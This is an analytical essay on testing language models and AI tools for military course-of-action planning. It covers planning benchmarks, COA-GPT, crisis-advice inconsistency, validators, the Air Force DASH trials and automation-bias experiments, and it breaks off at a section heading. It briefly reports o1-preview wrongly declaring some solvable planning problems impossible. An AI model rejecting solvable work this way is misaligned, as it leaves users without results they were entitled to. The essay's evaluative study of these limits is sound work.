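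GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 34.3 per cent of the ordinary problems, 4.3 per cent of the Mystery problems and 2 per cent when random strings replaced the words. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes probably came from matching patterns in familiar text. In another part of the benchmark, an unexpected event moved a block partway through a plan, and GPT-4 produced a valid new plan in 48.1 per cent of cases.

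Reasoning models have done better than earlier models on these problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of the Mystery problems and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. The best earlier model on the ordinary problems, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6 per cent of them, and no earlier model had reached 5 per cent on Mystery. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, a set of problems about moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

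o1-preview still struggled with longer plans. Its score fell to 23.6 per cent on 110 larger Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps, even with the familiar words. Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 problems so that the goal was impossible. The model recognised this in 27 of them, returned an empty plan without explanation in 19, and wrote out a complete plan for the other 54. If a staff asked a model with this weakness how to get a convoy across by six, and it couldn't be done, the model would often return a timetable anyway. The new ability to call a problem impossible also led o1-preview to reject some problems that could be solved, including 11.5 per cent of the solvable problems written with random strings.

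All these scores are now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems. The current version of the paper includes a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the answer. Specialised planning programs had 30 minutes per task. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

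| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The language models also managed long plans, several of them over 200 steps. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 13 per cent of 200-step plans. At 99.9 per cent it would complete about 82 per cent. The language models need clusters of specialised chips, though, while Scorpion Maidu runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds.

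A different choice of the eight kinds of problem could easily have reversed Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planning program Scorpion Maidu. Gemini did better on four kinds and worse on the other four, which include the two that most resemble military movement. In Transport, where vehicles deliver packages over a road network, Gemini solved 30 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 33. In Rovers, where several vehicles explore an area, collect samples and images and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Much of Gemini's lead came from Childsnack, a problem about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where it solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23.

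The drop in performance on renamed tasks has shrunk with newer models, from 41 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Familiarity with the puzzles may explain some of Gemini's success, since its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight from their structure, including Blocksworld and Transport. But memory can't account for most of it, because on the four puzzles Gemini never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134.

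These results are good evidence that strange wording is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, but weaker evidence that models can handle new kinds of problem. Renaming changes the words but not the rules, and all eight sets of rules come from a public competition. Corrêa and colleagues also gave the model a complete and exact statement of the rules each time, which is more than a headquarters usually has when the enemy does something new.

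Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 tasks and Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126, but their failures carry different risks. A planning program like Scorpion Maidu returns no plan when it runs out of time, so its user knows that it has failed. A language model can return an invalid plan in the same format as a valid one, so its user may not notice the failure.

### COA-GPT's simulated battle

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT against an enemy in a StarCraft II scenario called Operation TigerClaw. A force of 16 units, mostly tanks, attacks across a dry riverbed in Iraq to seize an objective defended by 17 enemy units on the far side. Game units represent the real equipment, with their speed, health, weapon range and damage modified. The enemy units move to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fire on anything that comes within range, while their single aviation unit flies a fixed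 patrol.

The doctrine in the prompt was only a few sentences long. It listed the forms of manoeuvre (such as a flank attack or an envelopment), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. COA-GPT could order each unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit received one order at the start and followed it for the rest of the battle.

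The score added 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat over a bridge. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then destroyed therefore earned the same 10 points as a unit that crossed and survived without firing. The published scoring rules include no points for seizing the objective.

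Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert, who played 15 games in real time, and with programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of these programs needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn it. Without human help, the text version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than all the programs. After people corrected its plans, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of the human's average. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were higher because it could not change its orders once the battle began.

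The comparison is less solid than the 50 simulated battles per version suggest. Each version produced only five plans, which the researchers ran ten times each, and repeating a plan adds little information because StarCraft II is nearly deterministic. The corrections also included part of the plan, so some of the improvement came from whoever wrote them. For consistency, every version received the same two instructions, and the second assigned the scout to a named bridge and sent most of the other units in two groups against the enemy's artillery.

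The experiment also provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations. Goecks and Waytowich point out that COA-GPT can accept new terrain and forces without retraining, which is an advantage over the programs that learned one map. But they left tests on other maps and against a less predictable enemy to future work, so the quality of its plans in those conditions was unknown.

Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, criticises the system in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in a journal of the US Marine Corps University. The article compares the system's scores to the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and even accurate counts would not have measured the enemy's determination to keep fighting. A score based on destroyed units could likewise favour a plan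 that kills many of the enemy over one that wins with less fighting by slipping through a gap.

Gallitelli also objects that COA-GPT receives the exact position of every unit. In the language of the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, the test has no fog of war (uncertain or false information) and no friction (the accidents and delays that spoil simple plans). He warns of "tactical overfitting", meaning plans that are perfect for the simulation but useless outside it. He still sees benefits, especially speed. A human staff can usually develop two or three courses of action, while a system like this could offer dozens.

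Overfitting, strictly speaking, means fitting a model too closely to its training data. Nobody trained COA-GPT's language model on this map, so the term applies better to the programs that fought 112,000 battles there. In COA-GPT's case, Gallitelli has identified an untested assumption that a plan which scores well with perfect information will still work when some of the information is missing or wrong. His article contains no experiment, but researchers could easily test the assumption by removing a bridge from the map and leaving it in the prompt.

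In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted AIP, a commercial AI platform from the American software company Palantir, to develop courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The US government had asked companies for proposals on this task in 2024. The researchers first worked out what such a tool would have to do, then tuned a model on manuals and other military documents and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written.

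The tool produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, had trouble connecting with other systems and gave inconsistent output. Its most notable weakness was that it could not reliably draw a plan on a map, as staffs do, with symbols for units, routes and boundaries. This also removes a check, because drawing a plan can reveal errors that are easy to miss in the text, such as two companies on the same road. Schroder and colleagues recommend caution with commercial planning tools, and further work on specialised training and visual data. Their study is a proof of concept with one product, so it indicates what kinds of error to look for but not how often they occur.

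### Different advice about the same crisis

Inconsistency is easier to measure when a model answers the same question many times. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) described to five models a fictional confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the US president should do. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced by newer ones.

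In each run, a model answered 20 times in its own words. The researchers compared every pair of answers, 190 in all, and averaged the results:

inconsistency = average of [1 − B(answer i, answer j)]

B is a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. It gives 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. Inconsistency rises as B falls, so a high average inconsistency means that the answers differ a lot. To interpret the scores, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in substance.

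All five models scored well above what rewording alone would produce. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. The first answer was to withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more troops for now. The second was to request a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline between the two governments and $200 million to speed up automated defences for the naval task force. Replacing the names of the countries with colours made no significant difference for most models.

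Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. The default in these tests was 1. At 0.2 the answers were more alike, but the scores stayed above the level expected for answers with the same meaning. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so Shrivastava and colleagues used this setting to isolate the effect of wording. They wrote three equivalent versions of each point in the briefing and combined them at random into 20 briefings with the same content.

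According to the paper's abstract, rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but the detailed results show a smaller effect. When briefings were reworded without changing their meaning, the answers varied about as much as they did at a sampling temperature of 0.2, and GPT-4's varied less. For most models, larger changes to the crisis, the countries or the model's role had an effect closer to that of a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers assumed that these altered briefings called for the same decision, which is debatable.

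A staff officer who sets the temperature to zero therefore gets the same answer to the same text, but may get different advice after rephrasing a sentence. The different advice is not necessarily wrong, because an open question about a crisis has several defensible answers, and two human staffs would probably disagree too. The inconsistency fell when the models had to respond to one specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable options. The danger is that a commander who sees one answer may not realise that the next request would have produced another. Asking several times, as in the semantic entropy method, would show how much the answers vary.

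Park and colleagues describe newer simulations in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models play the leaders of opposing countries. They discuss strategy and escalation but not the effects of rewording. The large gains on renamed puzzles suggest that current models may be steadier than those of 2024, but the improvement may not carry over to crises, which usually lack the definite goal of a puzzle.

### Rejecting invalid plans automatically

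The most direct remedy for invalid plans is to put a validator between the model and the user. The model proposes a plan, the validator checks it, and the model tries again if the plan fails. For the plan with two streams, the validator could report that step 3 requires a bridge on the vehicle. Valmeekam and colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. In earlier tests it solved 82 per cent of a selection of Blocksworld problems and 70 per cent of Logistics problems, using language models that did much worse alone. It releases only plans that are valid under the stated rules. If it finds none, it releases nothing, though a valid plan may still exist.

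Another option is to have the language model translate the problem into PDDL and leave the search to a planning program. Fast Downward, one such program, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each. Valmeekam and colleagues consider language models very good at translating between formats. But the model may leave out a condition when it translates, and the planning program will then produce a plan that is correct for the translated problem but may not work for the original.

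A validator would be useful even for a system as simple as COA-GPT. The sample plan in Goecks and Waytowich's prompt uses an order that is not one of the two permitted, and its order for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's identification number. A person could easily miss a wrong digit in a ten-digit number, but a program that compared each order with the list of units and permitted commands would find both mistakes immediately.

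The validator cannot check whether its own description of the world is accurate. Like a search of the database, it would catch an invented Mill Bridge but miss a demolished one that is still listed, or a flooded road that nobody has recorded. It may even make these errors harder to notice, because staff who see the word "valid" may assume the route is open.

The description can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the rule for crossing a bridge requires only that the convoy is at the bridge and the bridge is standing. The validator will then accept a route that takes loaded fuel trucks over a footbridge. Someone who knows about trucks and bridges has to think of the weight limit and add it as a precondition. When a patrol reports that Mill Bridge is gone, staff can correct the entry once and rerun the validator on every waiting plan, and each plan that uses the bridge will fail at that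 step.

### What games and puzzles leave out

The puzzles in these benchmarks exclude much of what makes a convoy difficult to plan. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, however wasteful, and leave problems that involve time and quantities to future research, so their tests don't cover whether a convoy can arrive by six in the morning or carry enough fuel. The tests also assume that every action succeeds, every fact is known, and nobody interferes. The *PlanBench* paper warns that a good score does not guarantee correct or safe plans in practice.

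Some puzzles are also hard in ways that staff work is not. Staff work doesn't involve moving 477 blocks in more than a thousand steps, and real orders use words whose meaning helps the model. A poor score on the largest Rovers tasks therefore does not prove that a model would plan a patrol badly.

StarCraft II adds combat and an enemy, but the enemy in the TigerClaw scenario does not use deception and never changes its plan. A real opponent who learned that the attacker's software favoured one crossing could mine that crossing. Fixed maps also leave out civilians, damaged radios and tired drivers.

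Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, describes the missing element as judgement under uncertainty. She separates reasoning that follows rules from reasoning that has to continue when the rules no longer fit. Her example of the second kind is a factory in Iraq that American aircraft bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk factory, but the United States called the sign a ruse and said the plant made biological weapons. What the factory made is still disputed. A planner would have had to judge whether it had ever made milk, whether the Iraqis had converted it, and why the sign was in English.

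Cummings argues for a ban on generative AI in weapon control, which is a different use from drafting plans for a staff. She also cites a success rate of about 12 per cent for GPT-4 on planning tasks, and newer models score much higher. Her example does not depend on that figure. A validator could confirm that the aircraft had enough fuel and a clear route to the factory, but it would have had to rely on the information it was given about what was inside.

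## Trials with serving military staff

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of short trials in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that test tools with the people who would use them. Tests based on puzzles and simulated battles leave these people out. In each DASH trial, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one task. Air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft during a fight, then use it in a simulation. The tasks come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The Air Force runs the trials itself, and its public affairs staff wrote many of the published accounts.

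### Faster plans with subtle errors

In DASH-1, held in April 2025, participants had to choose what to do about a unit or event, such as strike, rescue or resupply it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then through similar ones with prototypes from four companies and an Air Force team. With the prototypes, average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software found three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

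He gave no number. If he meant the error rate, three times as many valid solutions would come with about three times as many invalid ones. The staff also used the tools after practising on a similar scenario, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* cites the Air Force's "initial analysis" as the source of the results.

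The task in DASH-2, held in July 2025, was to match weapons to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That makes the software's response time about 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a factor of 400, based on plans per second. Col. John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster.

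Claude also said that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a target in cloudy weather. Infrared sensors detect heat, which cloud can block. Such a plan may fail even if the weapon, aircraft and target are all real and within range of each other. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

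Claude explained that the program had left out a relevant factor. The error resembles the invalid plans in the puzzle experiments. It is not a hallucination in the strict sense, despite the headline, because the tool invented nothing. A validator with a rule about cloud would reject the plan, but Claude said that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message.

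Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Invalid recommendations would have fallen from about 30 per cent to less than 10, so one fault accounted for at least two-thirds of them. The developer can therefore remove most of the errors with one repair. Until then, the same fault can affect every course of action the tool produces, so a commander who receives ten of them does not have ten independent chances of a good plan. If the tool ignores cloud, for example, all ten may depend on infrared weapons.

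### The burden of review

Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. This is only an illustration, because the 70 per cent and 6,000 figures may not come from the same tool. The table repeats the calculation for other validity rates.

| Share of proposals that are valid | Invalid among 6,000 | Invalid among the 300 for one problem |
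|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 |
| 90% | 600 | 30 |
| 97% | 180 | 9 |

Reading 6,000 proposals at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. In practice nobody would read them all, because the tools rank them by the commander's intent and the current situation. But reading just the top ten for each of 20 problems would still take more than three hours, and the experiment lasted only one hour.

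Ranking helps only if it accounts for whatever makes a proposal fail. A program that ignores cloud when it generates plans will probably ignore it when it ranks them, and may put a plan that uses an infrared weapon at the top. A reviewer could start with what the leading proposals have in common instead of reading each one separately. If eight of the top ten use infrared weapons, the reviewer can check the weather forecast once for all eight.

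The Air Force expects the software to take over more of this sorting. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a person in the loop, who helps to create the options, from a person on the loop, who makes the final decision after a computer has recommended, prioritised and sequenced them. A person on the loop may never see a good plan that the computer ranked low. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, then in charge of the Air Force's command and control programmes, recommends starting with narrow uses in which staff still have a good idea of what the answer should look like, so that they can second-guess the system.

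### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and American, Canadian and British staff took part. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. Ohlund said that his team had observed no hallucinations.

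The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for the people as a group. Henley gives no figure for the other tools, and does not say how many plans the assessors judged or whether they knew which plans came from software. Picking out the best result afterwards exaggerates how good that tool is. If seven tools each produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and assessors judged 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 97 per cent. Luck of this kind could not explain the 49-point gap between machine and human, but it could make a tool that fails one time in ten look like one that fails one time in 33, a difference that matters to a commander deciding how carefully to read the plans.

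Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the conditions were also hard on the staff, who had one hour to solve problems involving several services, though most had trained for air operations. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure. Because real performance data is classified, everyone worked from unclassified approximations, so staff could not rely on figures they already knew.

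People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers and their chances of defeating a given target. Many of the people felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it. The software retained all of it, and the company with the best tool had also prepared the material for that tool. Ohlund said the company "had normalized all the data", adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives.

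Experienced planners with familiar data would probably have done better than 48 per cent. But tired people in war also face problems they have not trained for, so the figure is relevant to some real situations. A bigger limitation is that the percentages compare people alone with software alone, whereas the Air Force wants them to work together. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her estimate need not conflict with the 97 per cent figure, because a plan can be viable without being complete, and she may have used a different tool. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

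DASH-3 did little to test whether developers had corrected the error with infrared weapons. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. SIGNAL Media describes weather data as a key focus of the trial, but Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus. Neither account mentions a test of whether a tool would now reject an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions.

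The reported absence of hallucinations also needs careful interpretation. Henley defines hallucinations broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Even the best tool produced some by that definition, since 3 per cent of its plans failed, so Ohlund's team presumably meant something narrower. The result also depends on how many statements the team checked. By a common statistical rule, if a random sample of n statements contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If the team checked 300 statements, the rate could still be 1 per cent, or two false claims in a plan with 200.

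### Why a short, clean briefing suppresses hallucination

Even so, the conditions of DASH-3 make a low rate plausible. Twenty pages contain perhaps 10,000 words, which a current language model can take in at once. The tool does not have to search a large store of records, where it could miss the right one. The model can copy a missile's range from the briefing instead of recalling it from training. The models in Farquhar and colleagues' tests made few mistakes when they had the relevant passages.

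A closed set of documents also makes invented facts easier to catch. It contains a complete list of the available weapons, so a simple program can reject any plan that names a weapon not on the list. The organisers controlled both the problems and the briefing, so the briefing probably contained most of the facts that the problems required. If so, the tools faced few questions that the briefing couldn't answer, and language models are most likely to invent facts in response to such questions.

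Data preparation prevents a different mistake, in which the tool finds the right record but misreads it. Suppose one spreadsheet gives missile ranges in kilometres and another in nautical miles. If the tool reads a range of 150 kilometres as 150 nautical miles (278 kilometres), it may assign the missile to a target 200 kilometres away, beyond its actual range. Converting both spreadsheets to the same unit beforehand prevents this. Giving each weapon a single name and writing out abbreviations also helps. Ohlund specifically warned about language models that have not been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

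This safeguard requires people who understand the data to prepare it, and the time of less than a minute does not include that work. They can also make mistakes. If they turn a paragraph into a row of a table and drop a condition, such as the hours when a jammer is available, every plan will ignore that condition. Formatting the data also does not correct false entries, so a table can still list the demolished Mill Bridge. Like the COA-GPT experiment, DASH-3 was unlikely to reveal this kind of error unless the organisers planted a false entry.

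A wartime headquarters has much messier data than the DASH-3 briefing did. Units report at different times, contradict one another and use different formats. DefenseScoop reports that even in DASH-2, companies struggled to combine their sources in a common data layer. Cropsey counted incompatible formats among his toughest problems, and Maj. Gen. Michele Edmondson told the same conference that the Air Force struggles with data integrity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The DASH-3 result therefore applies to clean, closed data and does not provide an error rate for a live feed.

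A staff can still use the method on a small scale. Before an operation, it can prepare tables of information that changes slowly, such as weapon ranges, bridge limits and abbreviations, and make one person responsible for each table. The tool can then mark any statement that does not come from these tables so that reviewers can concentrate on those statements. Information that changes by the hour, such as a convoy's position, will still need checking as it arrives.

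### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger trial called MASH, with Space Force personnel among the operators. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the tool they completed five or six. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes the staff as expert evaluators who looked for limitations in the software's logic while developers sat behind them and made changes. She gives no error rate. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and gave only early trends in speed and the number of viable options.

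Error rates matter more when tools work in sequence, because one tool's mistake becomes the next tool's input. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole sequence is right 91 per cent of the time. This falls to 73 per cent if each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, and to 34 per cent if each is right 70 per cent of the time. Across all 13 steps towards an executable plan, 97 per cent at each step would leave 67 per cent of plans free of error. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools can also produce outputs that are valid separately but conflict when combined. For example, two plans might depend on the same tanker aircraft at the same time.

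The next DASH trial took place in July 2026, judging by the date on a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The Air Force published that account on 8 September, according to Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026). The account gives no error rate, viability percentage or count of hallucinations, so readers outside the Air Force cannot tell from it whether the tools have improved since DASH-3.

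The Air Force used software to assess each run with and without the companies' tools, and the results were shown to staff and developers immediately. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run. This is a concept shift, because the right answer changes although the target does not. Error rates from before and after such a change would be some of the most useful figures the trial could provide. Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make viability harder to judge.

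### A language model in the planning team

The DASH tools performed narrow tasks in an hour or less. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), a War on the Rocks article, describes the results of a trial that gave planning teams a general language-model tool for longer exercises. The trial took place at the US Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers. Chapa represented the faculty, and Cantu had graduated from the college's course. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to the tool in four of the college's five planning exercises. The college surveyed them, and the vendor recorded how much they used it.

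Students used the tool most during mission analysis, the early step in which a team works out what its orders require. They used it less later, when teams developed and compared courses of action. Many students had little experience with such tools and became frustrated when they could not get useful results. They also tended to ask one another instead of the software. Those who kept using the tool reported getting better answers in the later steps.

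Chapa and Cantu recognise that these students may have kept using the tool because they were already satisfied with it. If five students rate its answers at 8 out of 10 and five rate them at 4, the average is 6. If the five less satisfied students then stop using it, the average rises to 8 although no answer has improved. The article also suggests that the students who continued may have learned to write better requests. A college could separate the two explanations by assigning students at random to keep using the tool and having instructors grade the answers without knowing who requested them.

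The students knew that language models hallucinate, and this affected when they used the tool. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner than when he worked in his own field. He expected it to be better at basic knowledge of an unfamiliar subject than at advanced knowledge of his own. His expectation was reasonable, but it meant that people relied on the tool most in subjects where they were least able to notice a subtle error. In the final exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found the tool's answers redundant.

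DASH-2 raised the same difficulty. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the software made him consider space and naval assets he would not have thought of, but he lacked the training to make full use of them. A planner in his position might accept a flawed proposal for a naval weapon because it looks sensible. Experiments on automation bias measure this risk directly. Sending each proposal to a specialist in the relevant field would help, but it would take up some of the time the tool saved.

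Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams compare their own analysis with the model's at fixed points in the planning process. The comparison is more useful if people finish their own analysis first, because they are then less likely to repeat the model's mistakes. The college's trial describes how officers use a language model, but it did not count hallucinations or grade plans made with and without the tool, so it does not show how often a model misleads officers.

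### Trials by other armed forces

No other armed force appears to have published a comparison like DASH-3's. Canadian and British staff have taken part in DASH, and in October 2026 the US Army reported a planning exercise in which its III Armored Corps tested AI tools with British and Polish partners. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* mentions the exercise but gives no results for the tools' accuracy. The US Army's trial of COA-GPT at Fort Irwin also has no published error rate.

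Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for a guide to AI planning, cites results from Thunderforge, a project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36 per cent is the vendor's claim about planning time, and the advertisement gives no error rate.

Exercises can also create wrong data. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one program summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose a response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer may take the three matching reports for confirmation, although all three come from one invented event. A similar error happened without AI on 9 November 1979, when someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. Staff identified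 the error in less than six minutes, but fighters had already taken off. A machine-readable label that stays attached to every exercise record would guard against this.

### What a two-week trial can establish

A small trial can prove that a type of error occurs, because one case is enough. Claude's account of the infrared weapon provides one, and it is more credible because he was part of the project and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. A small trial can also reveal a very large effect, such as the difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes. It is much worse at measuring rare errors, which may not occur at all in two weeks.

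Users' enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because staff could judge well whether a tool saved them time but could not easily judge how many of its errors they had missed. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on DASH, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect" but that staff would love to have them tomorrow.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 practices for testing military systems. Confidence in a tool requires a claim about how it will perform, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the conditions of use. They found that this argument is the weakest of the three for AI agents, which choose their own sources, use other software and retain information between tasks. An agent that has stored a month of messages is not quite the same system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it. Their analysis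 excludes simpler tools that answer one request and retain nothing, but it applies to Agent Network, which the Department of War has promised to test rigorously.

They think testing can support narrower claims, provided the methods mature. A tester might specify the kinds of mission, the data and the permitted actions, measure how much results vary between runs, and set a date or event after which the evidence expires. For DASH-3, such a claim would cover one tool, working from about 20 pages that its developer had prepared, on problems like those in the trial. A change in the data format, for example, could require a new test.

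Organisers of future trials could give each tool both the original and the cleaned briefing, hide from the assessors which plans came from software, and publish results for every tool. They could also include a bridge in the briefing, add a patrol report of its demolition to the messages, and count how many plans still send a convoy across it.

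## Experiments on people who check AI advice

Armed forces count on people to notice when a tool gives bad advice, such as a route over a bridge that no longer exists. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, makes people less likely to notice. A reviewer may approve a bad recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook a danger because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Most experiments measure only errors of commission, by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a test in which ten expert reviewers accepted deceptive reports about cyber threats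 as often as authentic ones.

### Identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

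Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds they received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The researchers chose at random whether this advice was right or wrong.

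People's reliance on the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge of AI increased. Those with the least background in AI switched their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. Switching is the right choice when the advice is correct, so these rates measure reliance and do not show that experts caught more errors.

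In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to identify the aircraft themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

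West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the experiment can't confirm this because the cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and the cadets were volunteers from a single course. The advice also gave only an identification and a line about how well tested its source was, whereas a language model would have added a paragraph of reasons.

### A chatbot with planted errors

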